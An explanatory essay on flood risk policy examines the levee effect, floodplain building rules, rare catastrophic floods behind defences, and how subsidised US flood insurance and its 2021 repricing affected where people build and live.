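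The line can also move to fit the buildings. In *The Shape of Regulation*, Ostriker and Russo (2025) note that landowners can have developed land removed from the high-risk zone by showing that the map is wrong or by raising the ground with earth. They studied forty years of map updates in Florida and found that the zones became more irregular in shape, mainly in highly developed areas. These changes were unrelated to changes in risk from adaptation. Some houses just outside the zone on a modern map may be outside it because someone redrew the line around them.

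Ostriker and Russo (2022) avoided this problem by digitising the original 1970s and 1980s maps for parts of eleven Florida counties. The mapmakers used land elevations that could be wrong by metres, so land just inside the line was probably no more dangerous than land just outside it. Before the maps, land use did not change abruptly at the line either. Today there is 9% less development just inside the line than just outside. Some developers may have built outside the line instead, as Sanchez's explanation would predict, and others may have decided not to build.

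### Did land-use rules end the levee effect?

Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect in the United States weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws restricting floodplain development. This explanation fits the timing of the National Flood Insurance Program. Congress created the program in 1968, and communities mostly joined it, and accepted its building rules, in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

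There is also good evidence that such rules work. Ostriker and Russo report on an LSE blog that the rules reduced new development in Florida's floodplains by almost a fifth over forty years. In their 2022 study, they also found that the rules increased the elevated share of new houses by 27 percentage points. They estimated, using a model of the housing market, that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. Only a quarter of that reduction came from moving new building to safer land, and the rest came from elevating the houses that people still built in the zone. A study that only counted houses would therefore miss most of the benefit.

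But these rules may not explain the change behind levees. Once FEMA accredits a levee and takes the land behind it out of the high-risk zone, the federal rules for that zone no longer apply there. If anything, the rules should have made the levee effect stronger after the 1970s, because a developer could now avoid the cost of raising houses by building behind an accredited levee. Some local governments may have restricted building there themselves, but that would be an effect of local zoning, not the federal flood zone.

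The reversal could have other causes. Towns may have built their first levees where demand for land was strongest, leaving later levees to protect farmland or neighbourhoods that were already full. Georgic and Klaiber's finding that the effect shrinks over the decades is a separate matter, because it concerns a levee's age rather than its construction date. Researchers could test the legal explanation by comparing building behind levees before and after accreditation, using the accreditation dates Vinnakota compiled to study insurance purchases. If building sped up after accreditation, it would be hard to argue that federal flood-zone rules ended the levee effect.

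Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that the average American city now builds fewer structures in floodplains than it would if it chose sites at random. Louisiana and Florida account for the vast majority of floodplain construction this century. In New Jersey, more than three-quarters of towns reduced floodplain development after the turn of the century, and around a quarter stopped it completely. These findings make it more plausible that local decisions can keep people off dangerous land. However, a count based on FEMA's high-risk zones would leave out land removed from those zones because of an accredited levee, where we would expect to see the levee effect.

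Even if the reversal is real, it doesn't undo the earlier building, and most of those houses probably still depend on their levees.

### Can building behind a levee be worth the risk?

Floodplains are often flat and close to ports and jobs, so people can gain from living there even after flood damage. Insurance Journal's *Counties with Levees Are Some of the Nation's Most Economically Sound* (2010) reports on a study by Ezra Boyd, a graduate student at Louisiana State University. Levees.org, a nonprofit with an interest in levees, commissioned the study. Boyd concluded that the economic gains from development near water exceed flood losses. The 881 counties with levees or other flood defences made up 28% of American counties but held 55% of the population in 2004.

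This is weak evidence in favour of levees. Many people in a county with a levee don't live behind it, and cities that had already grown rich beside rivers could afford to build levees, so the levees may be a result of prosperity rather than its cause. Bradt and Aldy used housing market data and found less favourable results, with the costs of levees built by the Army Corps appearing to have exceeded their benefits. However, their method might miss gains to factories and farms, and an average for the whole programme doesn't show whether a particular levee was worth building.

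The general point behind Boyd's argument is still right. In the levee town, each house behind the levee has an expected flood loss of $1,000 a year. If living there saves a family $3,000 a year in commuting compared with living on dry ground, accepting the risk makes sense. If it saves them only $500, the house costs society more than it saves. But the family still gains if taxpayers cover more than half the flood damage, so their decision to live there doesn't show that the house was worth building.

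Pinter made a similar distinction about Sacramento when he told CapRadio that levees are appropriate for protecting dense, valuable development that already exists, such as the city's downtown. In Natomas, he said, developers took the profits while residents and taxpayers across the state and the country bore the long-term risk. That is a good reason to be more suspicious of a levee around empty land, but it doesn't rule one out, because people will still want to build in a valuable enough location even if they have to pay for the risk themselves.

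Ostriker and Russo's proposed remedy is a tax on each house equal to the social cost of its flood risk, instead of one set of rules for everyone inside the flood zone. They estimate that the tax would bring a net benefit of more than $2,700 per new house in Florida. The existing rules achieve at best about a tenth of the possible benefit, because they are too strict in the safer parts of the zone and still allow too much building in the most dangerous parts.

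## When does a flood defence replace small frequent losses with rare catastrophes?

A levee can leave a town's expected annual damage unchanged while replacing small, frequent losses with rare, much larger ones. In an invented example, a town has only two sizes of flood, a 10-year flood that costs $10 million and a 200-year flood that costs $100 million. The smaller flood contributes $1 million a year to the expected damage (10% of $10 million) and the larger one contributes $500,000 (0.5% of $100 million), for a total of $1.5 million. The town builds a levee that stops only the smaller flood, and over the following decades the property behind it triples. If the damage from the larger flood triples too, that flood now costs $300 million, and the expected damage is still $1.5 million a year.

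| | Cost of the 10-year flood | Cost of the 200-year flood | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $10 million | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Levee just finished | $0 | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| After property triples | $0 | $300 million | $1.5 million |

The expected damage returns to its original level, but all of it now comes from one event that costs $300 million. Without the levee, the town had a 96% chance of at least one 10-year flood in any 30 years. With it, the town has an 86% chance of no flood over the same period (0.995³⁰) and a 14% chance of a disaster three times as large as the worst it faced before. The standard deviation of the yearly loss, a measure of how much losses vary from year to year, rises from about $7.6 million to about $21 million.

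This is not necessarily bad, since the risk per house has fallen by two thirds. An insurer covering 200 such towns on separate rivers would expect about one flood a year among them and could pay for it by charging each town a little over $1.5 million a year.

The change matters most to people who can't spread their losses in this way. A town that can borrow at most $150 million can rebuild after the old 200-year flood but not after the new one. If residents then leave and the tax base shrinks, the town loses much more than the $300 million. An uninsured family might be able to replace its carpets every ten years but be unable to replace its house even once. Deaths matter too, because no fund can make up for them and a calculation of property damage leaves them out.

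The kind of defence also matters, since a levee is more likely than raised buildings to make losses all-or-nothing. Rasmussen, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty*, modelled several ways of protecting Manhattan. In their model, a levee that fails leaves the city with all the damage it would have had without one. If buildings are raised instead, a flood that reaches the raised floors is still shallower inside than it would otherwise have been.

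### How a town forgets

A levee can also make the rare flood worse because people lose practice at coping with small ones. Shopkeepers whose shops flood every few years learn which stock to move first and how long they have to move it. After decades without a flood, many of them have retired or sold up.

Preparing less can be a sensible response to a levee. Suppose a shopkeeper's preparations cost $300 a year and would save $20,000 in a flood. They save an average of $2,000 a year when the yearly chance of a flood is 10%, but only $100 if a levee reduces that chance to 0.5%. A shopkeeper who understands the risk perfectly might therefore stop preparing. But the rare flood would then do more damage, and some of it may fall on taxpayers or on employees who needed an evacuation plan.

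Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a mathematical model of how floods, levees and memory affect one another. Its first equation gives the share of a town that a flood destroys:

F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH) / αD) if W + ξH > H, and F = 0 otherwise

W is the height of the water above the riverbank, H is the height of the levee, and D is the distance from the river to the centre of the town. The constant α depends on the slope of the floodplain and the town's resilience. Levees raise the water by confining the river, and the constant ξ is that rise as a fraction of the levee's height. The modellers set it at 0.5, so a 10-metre levee raises the water by 5 metres.

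With their values, a town 2,000 metres from the river and without a levee loses 18% of its property when W is 4 metres and 26% when W is 6 metres. A 10-metre levee stops the smaller flood, because the water reaches only 9 metres. But the levee raises the larger flood to 11 metres, so the water overtops it and destroys 42% of the town's property. If the town has moved to within 1,000 metres of the river, that flood destroys 67%.

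Two more equations explain why the town moves:

dM/dt = −μM between floods

dD/dt = (M − D/λ) × φ/√G

M is the community's awareness of flood risk. Each flood raises it by F, or by only half of F if the town responds by raising its levees, because the new levees reassure people. Awareness then fades at 5% a year (μ = 0.05). After 10 years without a flood, 61% of it is left, and after 50 years only 8%. Higher levees lengthen the time between floods, so people have forgotten more when the next one comes.

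In the last equation, λ is the distance at which people would feel completely safe if their awareness were at its maximum. While memories are fresh, the town moves away from the river, and as they fade, it drifts back. G is the size of the town and φ sets how fast it can build elsewhere, so a large town moves more slowly than a small one. In two further equations, the town grows faster near the river and its levees decay. After a flood, the town raises its levees if the damage exceeded the cost of raising them and it can still afford the work.

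Di Baldassarre and colleagues used the model to simulate 2,000 years in an imaginary town. When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town, but the damage was moderate. When levees were cheap, floods were rare but did far more damage each time. The growth of the town with cheap levees depended on how quickly they deteriorated. It grew the least of the three versions compared if the levees lost about half their height in 200 years, but the most, despite the catastrophes, if they lost only about 5%.

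The model shows that these assumptions are enough to produce rare catastrophes, but it can't show that they are true. One assumption is that people learn about floods only by experiencing them. There is some support for this. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, 90% of whom named past floods as the main reason for their awareness, and only 5% of whom mentioned official information. But people in a town with good warnings and regular drills might remember the risk for much longer. The modellers call the model an "educated hypothesis" and say that nobody should use it to predict what will happen in a particular place.

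### Do people behind levees prepare less?

In 2005, Lismore, in New South Wales, finished a A$21 million levee that protects its business district only up to the 10-year flood. The chance of a larger flood within 12 years is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²), and the levee overtopped for the first time in March 2017. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing et al., 2018) reports a survey of 50 of the district's roughly 400 flood-prone businesses, carried out in the months before that flood. Of these businesses, 80% had a flood plan, compared with 97% of the 73 businesses in a 2002 survey. About a third overestimated how much protection the levee gave, and about a third thought preparing was less important than before. In a further survey after the flood, 14 of 15 businesses believed that the levee had left the community less prepared.

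The drop from 97% to 80% is probably too large to be due to sampling chance, but the levee may not have caused all of it. The researchers did the first survey face to face and the second by telephone. The first was also a year after a flood and the second more than 15 years after one, so memories would have faded even without a levee. But the levee may have contributed to that long gap between the last flood and the second survey. *To flee or not to flee*, by Opper, Gissing and colleagues, describes a flood in June 2005 as the new levee's first test, and the business district stayed dry. Gissing and colleagues add that flood education programmes may have prevented a larger decline.

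A survey from Tasmania makes the role of false security less clear. *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022) analyses 540 responses from people behind levees that a 200-year flood would overtop. As many as 63% overestimated the protection, and only 11% had a written flood plan. But people who knew their building could flood were not significantly more likely to have a plan or flood insurance than those who thought it couldn't. Correcting people's beliefs about a levee might therefore do little to make them prepare. The survey can't show whether the levees reduced preparation, because its results can't be compared with an earlier survey or with people who live without a levee.

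### Two banks of the Jamuna

Bangladesh allows a better comparison because in the 1960s engineers built a long embankment on the west bank of the Jamuna River but not on the east bank, and the authorities maintained it well only in some places. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compared a protected rural area with an unprotected one, and the town of Sirajganj, which had strong defences, with the town of Gaibandha, which had weaker ones.

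Population density rose faster in the better-protected places. In another pair of districts, it grew by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected bank and by 10 on the other. This fits the building studies from the United States, although people may also have moved for other reasons.

The deaths are much weaker evidence. In the great flood of 2017, the protected rural area had 3 deaths per 100,000 people and the unprotected one had 1. The rate was 2 in the better-protected town and 1 in the other. Ferdous and colleagues attribute the pattern to the levee effect, and they checked that similar shares of the protected and unprotected land had flooded (59% and 55%). But the protected rural area had only about 111,000 residents and the unprotected one about 146,000, so these rates amount to roughly three deaths in the first and one or two in the second. A single accident that killed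 several people could have reversed the result. Even if the risk were equal in both areas, three or more out of four deaths would occur in the protected area about a fifth of the time.

Ferdous and colleagues urge caution in using their results, and they also report that the better-protected areas suffer less damage in ordinary years and have had more economic growth. In the protected rural area, 42% of people had electricity, compared with 21% in the unprotected one. Flood deaths in Bangladesh as a whole have fallen over the decades relative to the area flooded. Researchers credit better warnings and education, among other things, so forgetting is not inevitable. In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015) contrast the levee effect with the warning systems and land-use changes that often follow a flood.

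Ferdous and colleagues describe an older case from Bangladesh. After levees were built at the village of Char Jabbar in 1964, many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. Without figures for similar villages that had no levees, we can't tell how many would have died anyway.

### Higher risk without any new houses

A levee can increase the danger to some houses even if nobody builds behind it. Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, simulated floods of several sizes in the Sny Island levee district, which covers 459 square kilometres, mostly in Illinois. They compared flooding with and without the levees, and also modelled levee failures.

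The levees prevent at least $51.1 million of damage a year, most of it to farming. But *Behind the Levee*, UC Davis' account of the research, reports that up to a third of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings in the district face a higher risk of flood damage with the levees than without them. This is because a levee forces the river to rise higher, so a failure is catastrophic and the water may reach houses on slightly raised ground that a natural flood would have left dry. The higher water also affects towns outside the district.

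The levees are maladaptive for those buildings, although the district as a whole still gains a great deal. They shift risk from low-lying fields to some of the homes, a change that the district total doesn't show. The farmers could in principle pay to raise those homes and still be better off. These results come from a model, though, and depend on the modellers' estimate of how likely the levees were to fail.

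### What went wrong in New Orleans?

Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005. The disaster is often cited as a standard example of the levee effect, but bad engineering and sinking land also contributed.

Floodwalls along the 17th Street and London Avenue canals collapsed before the water reached their tops. The defence itself failed, so the collapses are not evidence that protection encourages people to take risks. Better walls would have spared many neighbourhoods even with every house in the same place.

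The land was also sinking. *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (Wong and Keller, 2017) uses an average rate of 5.6 millimetres a year for the city's main ring of levees, or 28 centimetres in 50 years. Sinking lowers the walls relative to the sea and makes any flood deeper. A defence can contribute to the sinking, since wet soil shrinks when people drain it to build on.

Development behind the levees then determined how much the water could destroy. Burby, cited by Gissing and colleagues, concluded that building on flood-prone land behind levees had increased the damage from Katrina. Kates and others, cited by Ferdous and colleagues, similarly concluded that New Orleans' defences reduced the harm from frequent floods but helped increase exposure to rarer ones.

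Nobody can divide the blame for the disaster into percentages, because the effects of its causes multiplied. If faulty walls tripled the area that flooded and development tripled the property in each part of it, fixing either problem alone would have prevented two thirds of the loss, so neither excuses the other.

The same case shows why people should treat official return periods with care. Wong and Keller estimate that the levee ring alone probably protects the city against a flood somewhere between the 100-year and 500-year levels over the 50 years to 2065. They count only water coming over the top, and they point out that the chance of failure is probably higher than their estimate because levees can also leak or slip. A calculation of this kind before 2005 would have left out the collapse of the canal walls.

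### Is very high protection worth it?

The Netherlands has concentrated far more people and property behind dykes than New Orleans has. According to *Towards Improved Flood Defences*, a report on Dutch research into the country's safety standards, 60% of the land, where 9 million people live, would flood regularly without dykes and dunes.

High enough protection can outweigh even very rapid growth in the property behind it. If the town at the start of this section had a dyke that only a 10,000-year flood could overcome, and its property grew until that flood would cost $1 billion, its expected damage would be $100,000 a year. That is a fifteenth of what it faced with no levee, before counting the cost of the dyke. The chance of the disaster within 30 years would be 0.3%. But if the town neglected the dyke until a 500-year flood could break it, the expected damage would rise to $2 million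 a year, more than the town faced at the beginning.

Dutch law addresses both growth and neglect. The current standards took effect in January 2017 (Delta Programme, *Delta Decision*). They guarantee every resident a basic level of safety and require more where a flood would do great economic or social harm (national safety assessment, *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen*, 2023), so in principle the required protection can rise as a city grows. Water authorities must also check their main defences every twelve years and strengthen those that fall short (regional authority HHNK, *Assessing safety*).

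After the first round of checks ended in 2022, a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, gave a first estimate that almost 2,000 of about 3,500 kilometres of main defences need work. The government wants all of them to meet the standard by 2050. A dyke that falls short of a strict standard may still be very strong, but the Dutch do not yet have all the protection that the standards require. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* reports that the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, has called for annual spending on water to double just to guarantee basic flood safety.

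The Dutch approach is weakest in dealing with what happens if a dyke breaks anyway. In *Minister of I&W must look beyond 2050* (2023), the Netherlands Court of Audit calls for measures in front of, on and behind the dykes. Its summary of the audit found that the responsible minister had set no standards for limiting flood damage and was concentrating on strengthening dykes as cheaply as possible. Research cited in the Launceston article found that most Dutch people don't know how much protection their dykes give. Because that protection is so high, they may be right not to spend much time preparing, but they then depend more on the government to have planned an evacuation and kept hospitals and power stations off the lowest ground.

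## Does subsidised flood insurance keep people in harm's way?

A family might stay on a floodplain because someone else pays for much of the flood damage. In the United States, much of that money comes through the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968. *The Price of Risk* (Fabian, 2024) explains that most private insurers stopped covering floods after the Mississippi River disaster of 1927, so victims depended on federal disaster money. Under the programme, if a town adopted minimum building rules for its floodplain, its residents could buy federal flood insurance, often for less than their expected losses.

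The two sides of this bargain have opposite effects on risk. Cheap insurance makes living on the floodplain more attractive, while the rules make building there more expensive and the houses safer. Horn's testimony to Congress, *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* (2026), gives FEMA's estimate that the rules prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood losses a year. That figure doesn't include losses to houses that people built or kept on the floodplain because they could insure them.

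In May 2026 the programme had 4.55 million policies, about seven times as many as private insurers (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*, 2026). Congress has kept it going since 2017 with 36 short-term extensions (Hemenway, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, 2026). The latest runs through 11 December 2026 (National Association of Home Builders, *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11*, 2026). During the federal shutdown of October and November 2025, the programme's authority lapsed for 43 days, and nobody could buy or renew a federal flood policy.

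The programme also owes the Treasury $22.5 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) puts the interest at about $619 million a year, roughly 13% of the $4.6 billion that policyholders pay in. The debt alone doesn't prove that premiums are too low. An insurer that charged fair prices might also need a large loan after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but it would expect to repay the loan in quieter years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, thinks the flood programme will probably never repay its debt. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) attributes the debt largely to discounts that the law requires.

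### What a low premium changes

Suppose a home has expected flood losses of $3,000 a year, and its owner values living there $2,000 a year more than living in the next best place. If we ignore the insurer's running costs, a fair premium is $3,000.

| Yearly premium | Owner's gain from staying | What the owner does | What others pay | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | −$1,000 | Leaves | $0 | No loss |
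| $1,200 | $800 | Stays | $1,800 | Loses $1,000 |

At the lower premium, other people pay $1,800 a year and the owner gains $800. Both sides would be better off if those other people paid the owner $1,000 a year to leave, which is the economic case for buying out some flooded homes.

The subsidy doesn't change what many other owners do. Someone who values the site at $5,000 a year more than the next best one will stay at either premium, and someone who values it at $500 more will leave at either. Other people pay for the first owner's discount, but it doesn't put anyone in extra danger. Only owners who value the site at between $1,200 and $3,000 more stay because of the subsidy, so the harm depends on how many of them there are.

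Even unsubsidised insurance can keep people on a floodplain. Suppose an owner values her site at $3,500 a year and faces an expected flood loss of $3,000 a year. She would pay another $1,000 a year to avoid the risk of losing everything in one flood. Without insurance, staying feels like a cost of $4,000, so she leaves. With insurance at the fair price of $3,000, she stays and is $500 better off. Expected flood damage is higher than if she had left, but the site is worth more to her than that damage costs. Evidence that people stay once insurance becomes available is therefore not enough to show that the subsidy is harmful.

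### What happened when communities joined?

*Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?* (Dehring, Lastrapes and colleagues, 2014) compares housing permits and construction starts across Florida counties and years from 1975 to 2000, when almost all of the state's communities joined the programme. FEMA largely controlled when communities joined by deciding which places to map first, which reduces the risk that fast-growing towns chose to join earlier. About three quarters of the communities joined on the day their map was ready, and the order of joining was unrelated to their past economic growth.

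Permits and starts were 25 to 30% higher with membership. The increase came from inland counties, where housing activity rose by 50 to 70%. In coastal counties, where the flood risk was greater, the effect was not statistically significant. Dehring and colleagues suspect that the building rules cost so much on the coast that they cancelled out the attraction of cheap insurance.

This makes the study weaker evidence against the programme than the headline figure of 30% suggests. The study counted houses by county, so it couldn't show whether the extra inland houses were on floodplains or on dry ground. It also acknowledges that the programme might simply have met a demand for insurance that private companies did not, as in the example of the owner who pays a fair price and stays.

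Earlier research, which Dehring and colleagues summarise, was also mixed. In 1982, the GAO found no relationship between flood insurance and development, although 98 of the 115 people it surveyed thought that the insurance encouraged building. In a 1998 study of 42 beachfront communities, Cordes and Yezer found that permits for single-family homes rose by around 50% when a community entered the programme's initial "emergency" phase, but didn't rise further when it moved to the regular programme. The emergency phase offered the most heavily subsidised premiums, before a detailed map existed to set the required floor heights, so the insurance may have made building more attractive in these communities without the full cost of the rules.

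Peralta and Scott (2018) studied population instead of construction in *Moving to Flood Plains*, a draft presented at the American Economic Association's 2019 meeting. In the 1970s the government made rough maps of flood-prone communities. When FEMA later published a detailed map of one of these communities, that community had a year to join the programme or lose access to most disaster aid. Peralta and Scott used tax returns from 1990 to 2011 to compare counties with many such communities and counties with few, before and after the detailed maps appeared.

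They estimate that the programme raised the population of the high-risk counties by 4 to 5%. Most of the increase came from residents staying who would otherwise have left, with little sign of more people moving in. The two groups of counties had similar population trends before the maps came out. When the researchers instead compared counties by the date each one actually joined, populations had begun to diverge up to three years beforehand, which suggests that growth was influencing the decision to join.

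An effect of 4 to 5% on a whole county's population seems surprisingly large. If 10,000 of a county's 100,000 residents live on the floodplain, a 5% effect means 5,000 more people, which would increase the floodplain's population by half if they all lived there. Many floodplain residents don't buy the insurance. The estimate also shrank when the researchers allowed each county its own long-term trend, though it remained statistically significant. The evidence that the programme kept some people in risky places seems stronger than the evidence that it kept this many.

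The two studies' figures are compatible, because 30% is a change in yearly construction and 5% is a change in total population. If a county normally adds 2% to its housing each year, building 30% faster adds another 0.6% a year, so after about eight years the county would have 5% more housing than it otherwise would.

Homes that flood often would receive a large share of claims under any insurance scheme, even if every owner paid a fair premium, so their claims don't by themselves show that subsidies keep people in harm's way. Cackley (2026) reports in *Flood Risk Mitigation*, GAO testimony to Congress, that "repetitive loss" homes which nobody has raised, moved or otherwise protected make up about 2.5% of policies, and that homes with two or more losses have received 48% of all claims by value. The two figures cover different groups, since the 48% can include homes that someone has since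 raised or demolished. The worrying part is that FEMA cannot refuse to insure these owners on the basis of risk, and until recently it charged many of them far too little.

### What happened when the price changed?

FEMA began to correct its prices in October 2021 with a system called Risk Rating 2.0. Until then it had based premiums mainly on flood zone, building type and amount of cover, plus the house's elevation if it was in the high-risk zone. In Fabian's example, the owner of a single-family home with no basement and $200,000 of cover would have paid the same in Rhode Island as in Florida, despite Florida's much higher flood risk. Within a flood zone, the owner would also have paid the same whether the house was 10 feet from the sea or 100.

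The new system prices each property separately. It uses three commercial catastrophe models and accounts for distance to water, ground height, rebuilding cost and the risk of flooding from heavy rain. Some premiums fell, particularly along inland rivers, where FEMA had priced properties as though the danger were as great as on the coast. However, agents who used to look up premiums in a table now rely on an algorithm whose results are hard to explain to customers.

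This reform is a better test of the subsidy than a community's decision to join, because it changed the price of insurance but not the building rules or who could buy it. Fabian calculated the old and new premiums for a hypothetical house on each undeveloped plot he studied in Florida and North Carolina. He then compared construction from 2016 to 2023 between areas where the premium changed a lot and areas where it hardly changed.

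| | North Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Change in new development where premiums rose | −36% | −14% |
| Change in new development where premiums fell | No effect | +13% |
| Average effect of a 10% higher premium | −3.2% | −1.1% |

In Florida, building fell mainly on floodplains and in places with many second homes. Fabian interprets this as moral hazard, because people who already knew about the risk stopped building when they had to pay more of its cost. In North Carolina, building fell mainly outside the mapped floodplain, in places with little experience of hurricanes. He thinks the new premiums made people there aware of the danger. If he is right, the old premiums caused false security as well as moral hazard, and accurate prices could reduce both.

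The Florida result also fits Dehring and colleagues' explanation for why there was no clear effect on the coast. Fabian's comparison holds the rules constant, so the effect of the price can be seen.

His paper is a draft that covers only about two years after the reform, and some developers may have postponed their projects or built elsewhere. Moving a project to safer ground would be a good outcome, but total construction may then have fallen by less than these percentages. The reform is also better evidence about whether people build than about whether they stay. Buyers of new houses pay the new price straight away, whereas the law limits increases for existing policyholders to 18% a year on a main home. The owner in the earlier example, who pays $1,200, would still pay less than $2,000 after three increases and would have a reason to leave only after the fourth.

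### Did people leave, or just drop their insurance?

The median premium was $689 in December 2022, and GAO estimated that it would need to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. About a third of policyholders were already paying enough, but 9% would eventually need increases of more than 300%. *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press estimate that the typical policy now costs $1,100 a year, up roughly 90% in five years. The number of policies has fallen by roughly 500,000 over those five years.

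The reform probably explains part of this decline. Ortega and Petkov, whom Fabian cites, found that the reform made existing policyholders more likely to leave the programme and others less likely to join. But the programme had about 5.5 million policies in 2012, so about half of the fall since then came before the new prices took effect.

People who drop their flood insurance may stay in the floodplain. Dan Charlson, who lives in Lake Charles, Louisiana, told the Associated Press that he gave up his insurance when the premium rose from about $900 to $4,000. He had been flooded once in 50 years. If that is the true frequency, $4,000 is a fair price for insuring a house that would suffer $200,000 of damage in a flood, but one flood is far too few to estimate the frequency reliably.

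Higher premiums can therefore leave the same people in the same houses with less protection. In the earlier example, an owner without insurance would still lose an average of $3,000 a year, which is a good reason to leave. But owners might stay if they underestimate the risk, cannot find a buyer, or expect the government to help after a flood.

Economists call the last of these problems "charity hazard". If the owner expects disaster aid to cover more than a third of the losses, staying costs less than $2,000 a year and seems worthwhile again. Refusing to subsidise insurance may then achieve little, because the public will pay for the damage through disaster aid instead.

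The aid is usually too small to justify this gamble. FEMA's two main forms of help for households are capped at about $40,000 each, few people receive the maximum, and neither is available unless the president declares a disaster. FEMA typically won't help an uninsured home in a flood zone a second time. After the eastern Kentucky floods of 2022, which killed more than 40 people, its direct assistance came to nearly $90 million, about a fifth of the lowest estimate of rebuilding costs. People may still count on more help than they will get, but that would be a mistake about how much the government gives, not a sensible response to generous aid.

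Insurance can also reduce spending on disaster aid, which lowers the net cost of the subsidy. If the public would otherwise pay an uninsured owner an average of $800 a year in aid, a subsidy of $1,800 a year has a net cost of $1,000. One of the programme's original aims was to replace disaster payments with insurance, and GAO warns that people who drop their cover will rely more on federal aid.

### Whose risk does the public pay for?

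One criticism of the programme is that it helps wealthier owners live in risky places, while poorer households go without insurance and cannot afford to move. The old pricing system supports the first claim. The owner of a million-dollar house could buy $50,000 of cover for the same price as the owner of a $100,000 house next door, even though a flood would probably do much more damage to the expensive house. If low premiums encouraged people to build second homes in Florida, as Fabian's results suggest, some of the subsidy went to people who already had another home.

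Eastern Kentucky illustrates the second part. The Los Angeles Times reports that only 2.1% of properties in the area hit by the 2022 flood had federal insurance, although about 47% were at severe or extreme risk. Most of the affected residents lived on less than $30,000 a year, so a typical policy would take nearly 4% of their income. Most owners were also not required to buy insurance, and may not have known that they needed it, because only 18% of the buildings that flooded were inside a mapped high-risk zone.

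The criticism is a good argument against spreading discounts so widely, but not for ending them all. Gulf Coast premiums were among the most underpriced, and many of the people there who would have to pay more are poor. GAO objects that the 18% limit helps people whether or not they need it, while some who do need help don't get enough. GAO recommended replacing the discounts with assistance based on what people can afford, but Cackley reports that Congress had not acted on this by February 2026.

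If the government pays that assistance as a discount that a poor owner can use only on a flood policy, it still rewards her for staying. Suppose instead that the owner in the example receives $1,800 a year to spend on either a $3,000 premium or housing somewhere else. Staying would still leave her $800 better off, but leaving would now leave her $1,800 better off, so she would move, at no extra cost to anyone else.

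Insurance can also help people to leave after a flood. Bryant Matthews, whose family escaped the Kentucky flood, had a policy that paid off the rest of his mortgage, and the family found another home in a nearby town. Ronald Conley had no insurance, and could not move back into his damaged home until September 2026, more than four years after the flood. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but a household without a payout or savings may be stuck in a house it cannot sell.

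### Can a subsidy end on schedule?

The programme's first discounts went to houses built before FEMA had mapped their floodplain. Congress expected these discounts to be temporary because it assumed that floods and storms would eventually destroy the houses. In 2012 it voted to phase out the discounts over five years, but in 2014 it slowed the premium increases after a backlash from homeowners. About 15% of policies still had the discount in October 2023.

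Britain's equivalent, Flood Re, has had an end date from the beginning and is due to close in 2039. Since 2016, insurers have been able to pass a home's flood risk to this reinsurance scheme at a subsidised price, funded by a levy on home insurers. Homes built since 2009 are not eligible, so the scheme offers developers no subsidy for new houses on floodplains, although the owner of an older house might still stay because of it. The American experience suggests that excluding new homes is a more dependable safeguard than the end date. By 2039, many owners of older houses will be used to low premiums, and a government may find it hard to refuse them an extension.

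A council that President Trump set up to review FEMA proposed in May 2026 that some federal flood policies should gradually move to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warns that these companies would probably insure the safer houses and leave the programme with the most dangerous ones. Private insurers would also weaken the bargain of 1968, because towns would have less reason to enforce the building rules if their residents could easily buy private cover. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules prevent much of the expected flood damage in Florida, so a reform that removed the subsidy but weakened the rules could leave people in more danger.

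## Who bears the risk that a protective structure moves elsewhere?

A levee can deepen flooding in particular houses across the river, whose owners may have had no say in whether it was built, whereas a subsidy for flood insurance spreads losses thinly over millions of taxpayers.

A levee confines the river, which raises floodwater beside the levee, upstream and against the opposite bank. If the opposite bank is lower, the flood goes over it sooner. ProPublica's *To See How Levees Increase Flooding, We Built Our Own* describes a 2011 study by Reuben Heine and Nicholas Pinter of 13 levees in Illinois and Iowa, all of which increased flooding across the river or upstream, by up to five feet.

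How much a levee raises floodwater depends on the site, as GAO noted in 1995. Army Corps of Engineers officials stressed at the time that the Corps' levees and reservoirs together reduced flooding in the upper Mississippi basin. That can be true even if some towns are worse off. If reservoirs lower a flood by three feet everywhere and a levee raises it by four feet at the town opposite, that town gets an extra foot of water.

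### The Sny levees and their neighbours in Missouri

In Pinter and colleagues' model, the Sny Island levees in Illinois raise floodwater by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres compared with a river without levees. The rise reaches 8 feet (2.4 metres) at Hannibal, across the river in Missouri, according to UC Davis.

The local dispute is about a smaller rise. The Corps sets a maximum height for these levees. It surveyed 205 miles of them in Illinois, Missouri and Iowa and found that 80 miles were 2 to 4 feet too high. ProPublica's *New Model Shows Towns on the Wrong Side of an Illinois Levee* reports that the geographer Jonathan Remo used the Corps' own computer model to compare the actual heights with the authorised ones in a flood like that of 1993. The extra height would keep more than 16 feet of water off some land behind the Sny levees. Remo told St. Louis Public Radio (2018) that the river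 in Pike County, Missouri, would be between half a foot and 1.7 feet higher than with levees of the authorised height.

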